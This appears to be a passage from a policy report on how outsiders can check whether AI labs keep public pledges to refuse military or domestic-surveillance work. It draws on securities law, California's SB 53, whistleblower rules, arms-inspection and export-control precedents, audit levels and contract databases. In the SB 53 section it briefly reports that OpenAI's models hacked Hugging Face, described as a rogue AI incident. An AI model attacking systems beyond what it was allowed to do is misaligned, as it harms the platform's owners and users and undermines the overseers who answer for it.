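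Investors can sue only if they have also lost money. A secret surveillance contract could raise a lab's revenue and share price for years, so they may have no loss until somebody exposes the contract. Staying silent is also fairly safe legally, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that an omission violates the main antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a lab to publish fewer specific promises, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

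### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and turns some voluntary pledges into legal duties. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it if their annual revenue is $500 million or more. The law also penalizes false statements about risk. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and lets only the state attorney general sue. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

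The law does little to hold a lab to a stated refusal, because it covers only "catastrophic risk". Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also happen in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Mass surveillance would rarely qualify. The statute also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so it could exclude even an autonomous weapon that killed 60 people if the government used it lawfully, as a contract for "all lawful purposes" would allow.

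A lab that writes its own rules can leave itself room to dispute any breach, and ambiguous wording has already complicated enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office told the magazine only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

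In July OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's AI safety law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's author, Scott Wiener, considers the gap a mistake, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law, now wants a stronger one. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Illinois has passed one too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Labs do respond to legal deadlines. The Future of Life Institute found that five labs published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the documents had "weak teeth".

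### What can an employee safely report?

Employees often know about a broken promise long before anyone else. The same index found that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the problem, according to Morrison Foerster, a law firm. The list does not include journalists. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. The final text covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who negotiated a surveillance contract would probably not be protected. An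 employee who wins a retaliation case can get an injunction and attorneys' fees, but no damages under the act.

Federal law gives defense contractors' employees broader protection. They can tell an inspector general or a member of Congress, among others, about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement of a contract or a specific danger to the public. But Congress wrote these rules for contracts and grants, and it is uncertain whether they cover agreements known as "other transactions", such as OpenAI's. Intelligence work has a separate, narrower system, in which employees report to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

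All these laws have a gap for stated refusals. For example, an engineer at a lab could learn that a military unit is using the model to analyze purchased location data on Americans. If the lab has publicly promised this would not happen but the government's lawyers consider it legal, the engineer may have no violation of law to report, even though the promise has been broken.

The engineer also cannot legally give a classified document to a newspaper. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison per count, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense. Reality Winner, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months for giving reporters one classified report.

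Employees are freer to disclose business information, much of which is unclassified. Someone who knows that a prospectus misdescribes a contract's terms can tell the Securities and Exchange Commission without describing any operation. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million. Reporting to the SEC is probably the most useful legal channel for classified sales, but it works only if the lab has made a specific statement to investors.

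### How far do these rates carry over to military customers?

The 53% average and the 60% to 70% for Seoul are poor starting estimates of how often labs will keep a refusal that could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House and Seoul pledges mostly committed companies to do something and let them prove it with a document. The 53% average therefore measures documentation, and companies could have kept the Seoul promise with a few weeks of writing. A refusal commits a lab to abstain, and no document can prove that it has abstained on a network nobody else can see.

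The findings about what makes companies comply are more useful, but most are discouraging for pledges to refuse military or surveillance work. In Short and Toffel's study, government inspectors watched the companies and wanted them to comply. When a lab refuses surveillance work, the government is the customer and may want the lab to give in. It also controls the evidence and many of the penalties. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on its limits, whereas companies are usually punished for breaking their pledges.

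Lawsuits may fail to enforce these pledges, because the government can block evidence that would reveal state secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court in California voted six to five to dismiss a lawsuit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that the plaintiffs accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. The court ruled that the case could not proceed without risking state secrets, even though the defendant was a private company. A lawsuit over what a model did on a classified network could be dismissed for the same reason.

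AI labs may keep their pledges better than chemical companies did. Employees and reporters closely watch the policies of a handful of famous labs, whereas thousands of chemical plants could pollute with little notice. Refusing a contract also takes less sustained effort than rebuilding a factory. But these advantages mostly help before a lab signs, when staff can still object and the terms may become public. Once the model is running on a classified network, the pledge is more like Responsible Care in the 1990s, a promise with no independent inspector and no reliable penalty for breaking it.

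An outsider with no other information should therefore put the chance that a lab is keeping a specific refusal at about even, and lower for a vague one. This estimate is a judgment, since nobody has measured how often labs keep military refusals. It should be higher if someone independent of both the lab and the Pentagon can inspect the records, and lower if the lab has quietly rewritten similar promises before.

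## What can arms inspections and export checks teach?

Governments have spent decades inspecting secret sites whose owners don't want outsiders there. International inspectors visit reactors, chemical plants and military bases, and US officials track exported weapons to the armies that bought them. The results help show what an independent inspector could learn about a lab's refusal and how a customer might defeat the inspection.

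### How inspectors check nuclear and chemical promises

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promise not to build nuclear weapons and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare each declaration with the plant's records, count and weigh the material, seal containers, and install cameras that keep recording after they leave. They aim to notice if a state diverts enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. In 2024, the IAEA applied these safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 field checks.

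These methods work well at declared sites and poorly everywhere else. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the declared fuel at Iraq's Tuwaitha research center while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons program in other buildings there. The agency has since gained wider access in many states, and its inspectors can collect dust and test it for traces of undeclared work. In 1992, tests on samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea then refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. Although the inspectors had found the problem, no government imposed a penalty large enough to stop the program, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

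Inspectors can also lose access. Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. IAEA (2025) records that the agency's director general told Iran it had no right to suspend its safeguards agreement and asked it for a special report on its enriched uranium. The agency also admits that it can no longer draw a conclusion about states with little nuclear material that still have an old form of agreement limiting inspections.

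Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare their weapons and certain chemical factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors then visit the declared sites. By July 2023, the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW has been unable since 2014 to confirm that the previous government's declaration was accurate, according to a UN briefing in Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have helped inspectors reach undeclared sites, including a military base they visited in January (OPCW, 2026). In May 2026 the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared chemical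 munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Routine checks had missed these weapons for more than a decade, but the OPCW had never certified the declaration, so readers of its reports had reason to doubt it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including undeclared ones. The accused state can't refuse, though the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote. The state must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No member had ever requested a challenge inspection by 2020, even after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma had killed about 43 people (Greengarden, 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).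 The OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its readiness to carry one out. Governments are probably reluctant partly because one that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks reckless and may face a demand in return.

During a challenge inspection, the host may protect unrelated secrets through managed access, such as by covering equipment, logging off computers and removing sensitive papers. It can also limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the site makes. If the host limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors some other way. Managed access is the most useful idea in the convention for AI, because a military customer's records contain many secrets besides the one fact an outsider wants to know.

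States can also watch from a distance with satellites and other intelligence tools. This works for large, distinctive objects such as missile silos. It can show that an army has built a data center, but not what anyone asks the models inside.

### When does cheating pay?

An inspection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. In the simplest version, cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

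Suppose a lab has publicly refused domestic surveillance work and then secretly signs a $200 million contract for it, the same size as the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the whole sum as gain, although profit would be smaller. The chance of detection that would deter the lab depends on the penalty:

| Penalty if caught | A real or imagined penalty of that size | Chance of detection needed |
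|---|---|---|
| $1 million | The maximum for one violation of California's SB 53 | Even certainty is not enough |
| $324 million | All the penalties for export violations that the US Commerce Department imposed in 2025 | More than 62% |
| $1 billion | An imagined loss of customers and staff | More than 20% |
| $5 billion | Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement | More than 4% |

The export figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* and covers civil and criminal penalties against every company the bureau punished that year. One lab would therefore have to pay nearly two-thirds of an unusually high national total, and a penalty of that size would deter it only if detection were certain.

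Detection is far from certain today. If outsiders discover 20% of hidden breaches each year, they have a 49% chance of catching this breach within three years, and a penalty above $410 million would deter it. If they discover only 2% a year, as they might on classified networks, the chance falls to 6% and the penalty has to exceed $3.4 billion. An inspector who raised that chance to 70% would lower the necessary penalty to about $290 million.

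Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller condition for a state that is tempted to arm in secret. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret program succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a program that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, G is what the new weapons would gain it, and k is what the program costs. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the other state learns of the cheating. It includes λ because Coe and Vaynman assume that the other state will learn of any program that succeeds, for example through a nuclear test.

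Surveillance has no such moment, because it can succeed for years without producing anything outsiders can see. If λ is 90% and τ is 30%, a rival learns of a secret weapons program 93% of the time. With the same τ, outsiders would learn of a surveillance program only 30% of the time. Inspectors of AI use therefore have to be better at finding breaches than weapons inspectors, or the penalties have to be larger.

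### When the customer is the one cheating

The lab in the example breaks its own promise, but a customer can also break it without the lab's knowledge. Suppose a military unit accepts a ban on domestic surveillance, then ignores it. The unit gains intelligence, not revenue, and the lab's main threat is to withdraw the model. If the unit values the surveillance at $20 million and would spend $5 million switching to another company's model, even the certainty of being caught won't deter it. Switching is realistic because eight companies have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

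The lab also has little incentive to look for breaches, because it could lose the contract if it objected to one, and if it never looks, it can truthfully say that it knows of no violation.

Only someone with power over the customer can change this. Suppose a congressional committee could cut a $200 million program. If there is a 50% chance of detection and a 30% chance that the committee then acts, the unit expects to lose $30 million, more than the $20 million it gains. An inspector of military customers should therefore report to Congress as well as to the lab, and should say who broke the promise. Otherwise the public would blame a lab that its customer had deceived, or excuse a lab that had agreed to the forbidden use.

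### Can an inspection reveal too much?

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to arms inspections because an inspection has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, two states could always find an acceptable deal, no matter how tempting it was to cheat and even if detection were imperfect.

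Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They conclude that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Saddam later told an FBI interrogator that he had been more worried about inspections exposing Iraq's weakness to another enemy, Iran.

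The severity of the conflict depends on which other secrets are kept where inspectors need to look. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making bomb fuel with a ban on turning the fuel into bombs. Inspectors can check the first ban at a few large plants, but to check the second they might have to search many military bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

How well inspections work also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (*Dual Use Deception*, 2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. For each, they asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

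| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with remote observation or limited inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe use "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection could disclose too much. During the Cold War, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections of spacecraft could disclose too much. In their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and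 International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI." A nuclear inspector learns little about a country's tanks, but someone who inspects a general-purpose model may learn about everything the model supports.

### Does the same problem apply to a classified network?

Classified networks are very hard to inspect, partly because requests to the model rarely show on their own whether a use is forbidden, and the surrounding records that would show it may reveal informants, targets and planned operations.

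But these arguments concern rival states, and an inspector checking an American lab's refusal could be an American with a security clearance. The Pentagon would have to worry about leaks, as it does with its own staff, but not about giving its plans to an enemy. It already lets cleared OpenAI engineers work beside its personnel. The trade-off is therefore milder than the one Iraq faced. An agency may still fear embarrassment or a lawsuit, though, and may present that fear as a security concern.

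A check on a refusal also has a narrower aim than most arms control, because nobody has to limit the model's capabilities or count its copies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should manage behavior instead of capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone, and a promise not to conduct domestic surveillance is a promise about behavior. They acknowledge that this approach lets others respond only after the damage is done.

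Their 2025 proposal for making military AI easier to recognize helps less here. They suggest that states run it on separate networks or distinct hardware, or mark it with technical watermarks. The Pentagon already has separate networks, but the dispute is over where to draw the line between two military uses of the same model on the same network. It would be more useful to make analysts label each project with its purpose and legal authority, and to keep bulk data about Americans in a separate system that logs every query. An inspector could then start with the labels and open the sensitive records only where a label looked doubtful.

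Inspectors weigh nuclear material because operators can lie in their accounts. An analyst can also lie on a label, so outside verifiers could compare it with the analyst's orders, the databases the model opened and the invoices for purchased data. A false label would be evidence of intent, which would help prove a breach if the contract bans only "intentional" surveillance.

### What happens after an arms sale?

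Export controls are a closer parallel than arms treaties, because the supplier's government checks whether the customer does what it agreed to do. The US government sets conditions on the weapons that American companies sell abroad. Through the Blue Lantern program, State Department officials check that the buyer exists, that the order is genuine and, after delivery, that the buyer still has the goods and uses them as agreed.

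According to a summary of the program's fiscal year 2025 report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27% were unfavorable. The year before, they began 292 and closed 341, and the firm put the unfavorable share at more than a third. In South and Central Asia, the unfavorable share rose from about 17% to 50%. Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for possible checks, so the results are weak evidence about the average export. A change in which cases officials choose can also move the rate, so the overall fall doesn't prove that buyers became more honest.

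The most common cause of an unfavorable result in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. Officials could not confirm an order or delivery in 20 cases, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. The program counts a refusal against the buyer, so a buyer cannot avoid a bad result simply by refusing to cooperate. An unfavorable result can lead to a denied license, a place on the watch list or a referral for enforcement. Checks on a lab's stated refusals need the same rule, because a customer that blocks an inspector should not get the same result as one that passes.

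A separate program, Golden Sentry, covers weapons that the US government itself transfers to other governments. Defense Department staff at embassies must make at least one routine check each quarter, and every year they inventory the most sensitive items by serial number and check that storage is secure. In *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by February 2025. The State Department had reported only three to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had decided whether most of the others met the legal test for reporting. Staff had no clear guidance on which incidents to pass on, and the State Department took no action on one potential violation that GAO examined.

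The most relevant criticism, which GAO had already made in 2022, is that the monitoring was not designed to detect whether a buyer used American weapons for an unauthorized purpose. An official can count the night vision goggles on a shelf without learning whom the soldiers watched through them. Officials learned of 12 possible violations from news reports or social media, and of 15 because the foreign partner reported itself. Similarly, counting a lab's licenses or confirming which model a unit runs would not show what the unit uses the model for. An inspector of AI use has an advantage over a weapons inspector, however, because every request to a model can be logged.

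The Commerce Department checks exports of many firearms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In a February 2025 report on firearms, GAO recommended that the department address staffing gaps and potentially conflicting duties in its monitoring. Staff who promote a sale, or depend on a good relationship with the buyer, should not decide whether the buyer cheated. OpenAI's embedded engineers would have the same conflict if they had to judge whether a customer broke the rules.

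The comparison has one large flaw, because export checks rely on the supplier's side being stronger than the buyer. The US government acts on the supplier's side, and it can cut off a foreign buyer and withstand the buyer's anger. When a lab sells to the Pentagon, the buyer is the stronger party, so the inspector's power has to come from somewhere other than the lab.

### A check on a lab's refusal

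An inspection of a military customer could combine these lessons in six steps.

1. **Define the question.** The lab and the customer write down what counts as forbidden, including hard cases such as purchased location data and information about Americans that turns up in a foreign search.
2. **Appoint a cleared inspector.** Neither the lab nor the unit under inspection chooses, pays or can dismiss this person.
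3. **List the systems.** The customer declares every network and project that uses the model. The inspector compares the list with the cloud provider's bills and the lab's delivery records to look for gaps.
4. **Draw a sample.** The inspector, not the customer, picks projects at random and adds any that look suspicious. Tamper-evident logs make it harder for the customer to clean up the records first.
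5. **Read on site.** The inspector reads the records and the related orders in the customer's secure rooms, and takes no copies.
6. **Publish two answers on a fixed date.** Did the inspector get everything in the sample? Did the sample contain a forbidden use?

The two published answers would reveal nothing about any lawful operation. They need to be separate because a single "no violation found" could mean the inspector saw nothing wrong or was not allowed to see much. Because the report is due on a fixed date, outsiders would notice if it were suppressed. The inspector should also publish the size of the sample and the period it covers, while the details go to committees and the lab's cleared managers.

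The sampling method greatly affects an inspector's chance of encountering forbidden use. Suppose that 400 projects use the model, four of them conduct forbidden surveillance, and one request in 10,000 belongs to those four. An inspector who reads 5,000 requests drawn at random from the whole log has a 39% chance of seeing a forbidden request, and may not recognize it in isolation. If the inspector instead picks 100 projects at random and reads 50 requests from each, the chance of including at least one forbidden project is 69%, and the surrounding requests help explain its purpose. At 200 requests a day, either method takes one person 25 working days. Four such project inspections over two years, each with a new sample, would have a 99% chance of including a forbidden project at least once if the surveillance continued.

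One clean inspection of this kind should raise an outsider's confidence from 50% to about 76%, assuming the inspector recognizes every forbidden project in the sample and the customer has declared every system. Syria's record is a reason to doubt the second assumption. The inspector therefore also needs the equivalent of a challenge inspection, in which a committee, the lab or an employee with a specific allegation can send the inspector to a named unit at short notice. Some surprise visits should be routine, so that a visit doesn't amount to an accusation and the power doesn't go unused, as the OPCW's has.

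### How much assurance would it give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
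|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks of testing through an interface, and some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months of access to key systems, records and staff | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years of access to all models, decisions and relevant staff | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
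| 4, very high | Continuous checks, surprise visits and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon, and the cost estimates are very uncertain. Even so, a $1 million audit would cost only 0.5% of a $200 million contract.

A level 1 audit would add very little confidence in a military refusal, because the auditors would test a model and read the lab's policies, much as outside researchers already can. The check described above is closest to level 2 because it relies on samples and direct evidence, although its surprise visits come from level 4. Checking whether the Pentagon is running a hidden copy of the model would require a level 4 audit, which Brundage and colleagues consider infeasible today.

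The levels that Brundage and colleagues describe cover only access to the company, and an auditor with complete access to Anthropic would have found none of the Pentagon's prompts. The contract must therefore give the inspector access to the customer's systems as well. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchases, with stronger ones for defense, and they expect that level 4 would need government involvement and perhaps security clearances.

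They also propose that an audit's findings lapse when the conditions they were based on change. A finding that a lab has kept to a refusal should lapse when the customer installs a new model, moves to another network or amends the contract.

### Who should do the inspecting?

The Pentagon's inspector general has the best access, because the office already has cleared staff and a legal right to the department's records. It can also return to see whether anything has changed. The Intercept (2025) reports that the office's early reviews found the United States was not tracking sensitive weapons in Ukraine properly, and that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and checks. But the defense secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, provided he or she explains the decision to Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general,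 and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's. An inspector general who expected to be dismissed for a bad finding would be a weak check on the secretary who signed the contracts.

Congressional committees are independent of the Pentagon and control its budget, so they can penalize it financially. They can also make reporting routine. Congress recently required the Commerce Department to send committees annual reports on its end-use checks, as Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) explains. However, committees have few technical staff, so they are better placed to order an inspection and act on the result than to read 5,000 requests. The majority party also may not want to embarrass a president it supports.

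Private auditors are more likely to understand the models and to recognize a surveillance task that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. But they would need clearances that the government can withdraw, and they may hope for more work from the lab or the Pentagon. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3, they would also bar the audited company from paying its auditors. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports the payment rule.

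GAO is probably the best choice to lead. It works for Congress, its head serves a 15-year term, and it publicly criticized two departments in its arms transfer audit. Its access to intelligence agencies has long been disputed, so Congress would have to give it a legal right to inspect AI logs. GAO could hire private specialists for the technical work and leave urgent allegations to the inspector general, who can reach a military unit faster. If Congress won't pass such a law, the next best option is an inspector general's audit with a published finding, which would still be much stronger evidence than a review that the lab or the Pentagon commissioned.

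## Which signs can an outsider watch, and how much should each count?

Until someone has the right to inspect a customer's records, outsiders have to rely on what labs and governments publish. Much of it is free to search, but every source has gaps, and the largest are in military and intelligence work.

### Spending records

The US government lists its awards in two main databases, USAspending.gov and SAM.gov. USAspending.gov is better known, but it leaves out many "other transaction agreements", the flexible deals that the Pentagon used for all four labs in 2025. In *Federal Information Transparency*, Arkin (2026) told senators that GAO had found $77.5 billion of these Pentagon agreements from fiscal years 2021 through 2025 that were on SAM.gov but not on USAspending.gov. SAM.gov is therefore the better place to start looking for a lab's military work.

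SAM.gov has gaps too. According to GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*, the site's search covers only unclassified awards above a small minimum value, and users need an account. Poulson reports in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access* that users must also give a name and address and accept that the government may monitor their searches. This could deter a reporter who is protecting a source. An older official notice, FPDS's *DoD Data Availability*, describes a 90-day delay before Pentagon data appear. If the delay still applies, a search in December would miss a contract signed in October.

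Prototype deals are also hard to follow over time. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon's commitments through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. The Pentagon does not systematically track the standard contracts that follow a successful prototype, so a lab could move from a small trial to a large contract without the data linking the two.

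Spending is a poor measure of use because an agency could have thousands of users and barely appear in the spending totals. A 2025 deal offered federal agencies up to a year of Claude for $1 each (GSA, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced free licenses and half-price usage for governments.

### Agency inventories

Civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, asks them to state each use's purpose and vendor, and whether the system has a security authorization. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, twice as many as in 2024. Claude appears 25 times, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

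The true number is probably higher, because agencies may report common tasks together, such as drafting documents or writing code. An agency that drops a tool must list it as retired in the next inventory. If OMB keeps that rule, the 2026 inventories should show which civilian agencies stopped using Claude after President Trump's order.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from publishing AI inventories, and other agencies leave their national security systems out of theirs. Even where an inventory covers surveillance, it may not identify the lab. FedScoop reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Palantir tool called ELITE ("Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement"), which uses generative AI to extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. An ICE entry in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory that matches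 this description names Palantir as the vendor and Palantir's cloud as the authorized system, but describes the models only as "commercially available". An outsider can't tell from the entry whether any particular lab's model helps ICE find people.

Agencies also decide how closely the public can examine a use. They have to answer questions about testing, independent review and appeals only for deployed systems that they class as high-impact. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a language model that summarizes tips from the public and helps staff pick out urgent ones. DHS classed the system as "not high-impact".

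### One search, step by step

A search for OpenAI's military work shows how much an outsider can find, and how little it may settle.

1. **Write down the claim.** On March 2, 2026, OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services.
2. **Find the seller's legal name.** The Pentagon's June 2025 notice of its first award to the company names "OpenAI Public Sector LLC".
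3. **Find the seller's identifier.** HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial site's copy of the award record, gives it as VMHYEMJA9GF4.
4. **Search for the identifier.** The same code appears in HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, which records a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training", starting on October 16, 2025.
5. **Work out what was sold.** The record's product code, U012, is the government's category for information technology training. OpenAI was therefore probably teaching staff to use its tools, and not training a model on military data.
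6. **Compare the award with the claim.** Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency, so the award does not contradict OpenAI's statement.

The agreement was active when OpenAI made the statement. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found almost no public discussion of the agreement. Cyber Command and the NSA are closely linked, and Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, once led both at the same time. A useful question for OpenAI is therefore whether its promise covers an NSA analyst who uses ChatGPT while working with Cyber Command.

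The record of OpenAI's main Pentagon award is less helpful. The Pentagon last changed it on March 31, 2026, a month after OpenAI signed its deal for classified networks. It shows an extra year and a one-dollar increase in the award's potential value, to $1,999,999, but contains no reference to classified work. News reports usually cite $200 million, which is a ceiling about a hundred times the amount this record shows the Pentagon had committed.

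The same search would fail for xAI if the outsider searched by company name. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists awards to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, issued a press release the same day that names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had received its award in June, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting name, though HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* never mentions xAI.

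Outsiders also need to check that a record is real. Poulson reports that a security researcher planted two fake $1 subcontracts for OpenAI in official databases to expose a weakness. Arkin describes a genuine database entry for a subaward of $1 quintillion, far more than the world's economic output. Outsiders who find a surprising entry should call the contracting office before publishing it.

### Authorizations, job ads, filings and old web pages

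Security authorizations show where a product may run. The government's FedRAMP website lists cloud services approved for federal use, and the Pentagon assigns impact levels to its own systems. Warren's July letter notes that the eight companies with classified deals are to work at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified data. An authorization doesn't show whether anyone has used the product or for what purpose.

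Job advertisements can reveal plans before a contract appears. A lab that seeks engineers with top-secret clearances and a recent polygraph probably expects intelligence work, but it might also want staff who can enforce its limits. A lab can also recruit through a contractor without advertising.

Quarterly federal lobbying reports list the bills and topics a company lobbied on, which parts of government it contacted and roughly what it spent, but not which side it took. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A report that names a defense bill would show only that OpenAI had discussed it, so an outsider would also need OpenAI's letters or proposed amendments to check that claim.

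Securities filings are riskier to falsify, but they cover only what matters to investors. A lab with billions of dollars in revenue may not have to mention a $3.5 million training deal. When a company does file a contract, it can often redact commercially sensitive terms.

Archived web pages, such as those in the Internet Archive, are the best check on a lab's account of its own past. They can fill gaps like the one in OpenAI's changelog, which omits the removal of its military ban. Outsiders can also compare a lab's old announcements with government notices and later contracts. In 2025 OpenAI described its Pentagon pilot in terms of health care, purchasing data and cyber defense, and said every use had to follow its usage policies. The Pentagon's notice put "warfighting" first, and the 2026 contract allows "all lawful purposes".

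### Ten signs and their weights

The table below lists ten signs drawn from these sources and from evidence from contracts, past cases and inspections. Each sign helps show whether a lab is sincere, whether its refusal is binding, or whether the refusal is being kept. The likelihood ratios apply to one specific refusal, such as a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and compare a lab whose customers all respect the ban with a lab that has at least one customer who doesn't.

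All the ratios are judgments, since nobody has measured them. For example, suppose 30% of labs whose refusals hold would publish a full list of exceptions, compared with 15% of other labs. Seeing the list has a ratio of 30/15, or 2, and finding no list has a ratio of 70/85, or about 0.8.

| Sign | Question | Where to look | How cheaply a lab could fake it | Ratio if seen | Ratio if missing | Reason |
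|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated policy changes with reasons | Sincere | Changelogs, archived pages | Very cheaply | 1.25 | 0.8 | Any lab can write a plausible reason |
| Full list of exceptions | Binding | Usage policy, court records | Cheaply, until an unlisted exception comes out | 2 | 0.8 | A lab with an embarrassing exception would rather publish nothing |
| Full contract text with definitions | Binding | Lab's website, records requests | With difficulty, because the customer has a copy | 4 | 0.8 | Outsiders could see a weak clause |
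| Named deal lost over this limit | Sincere | Court records, customer's statements | Cheaply, unless the customer confirms it | 3 | 0.8 | An insincere lab would usually take the money |
| Supply route that permits monitoring | Kept | Sworn statements, technical documents | Cheap to claim, hard to demonstrate | 2 | 0.8 | A customer planning a forbidden use would avoid being watched |
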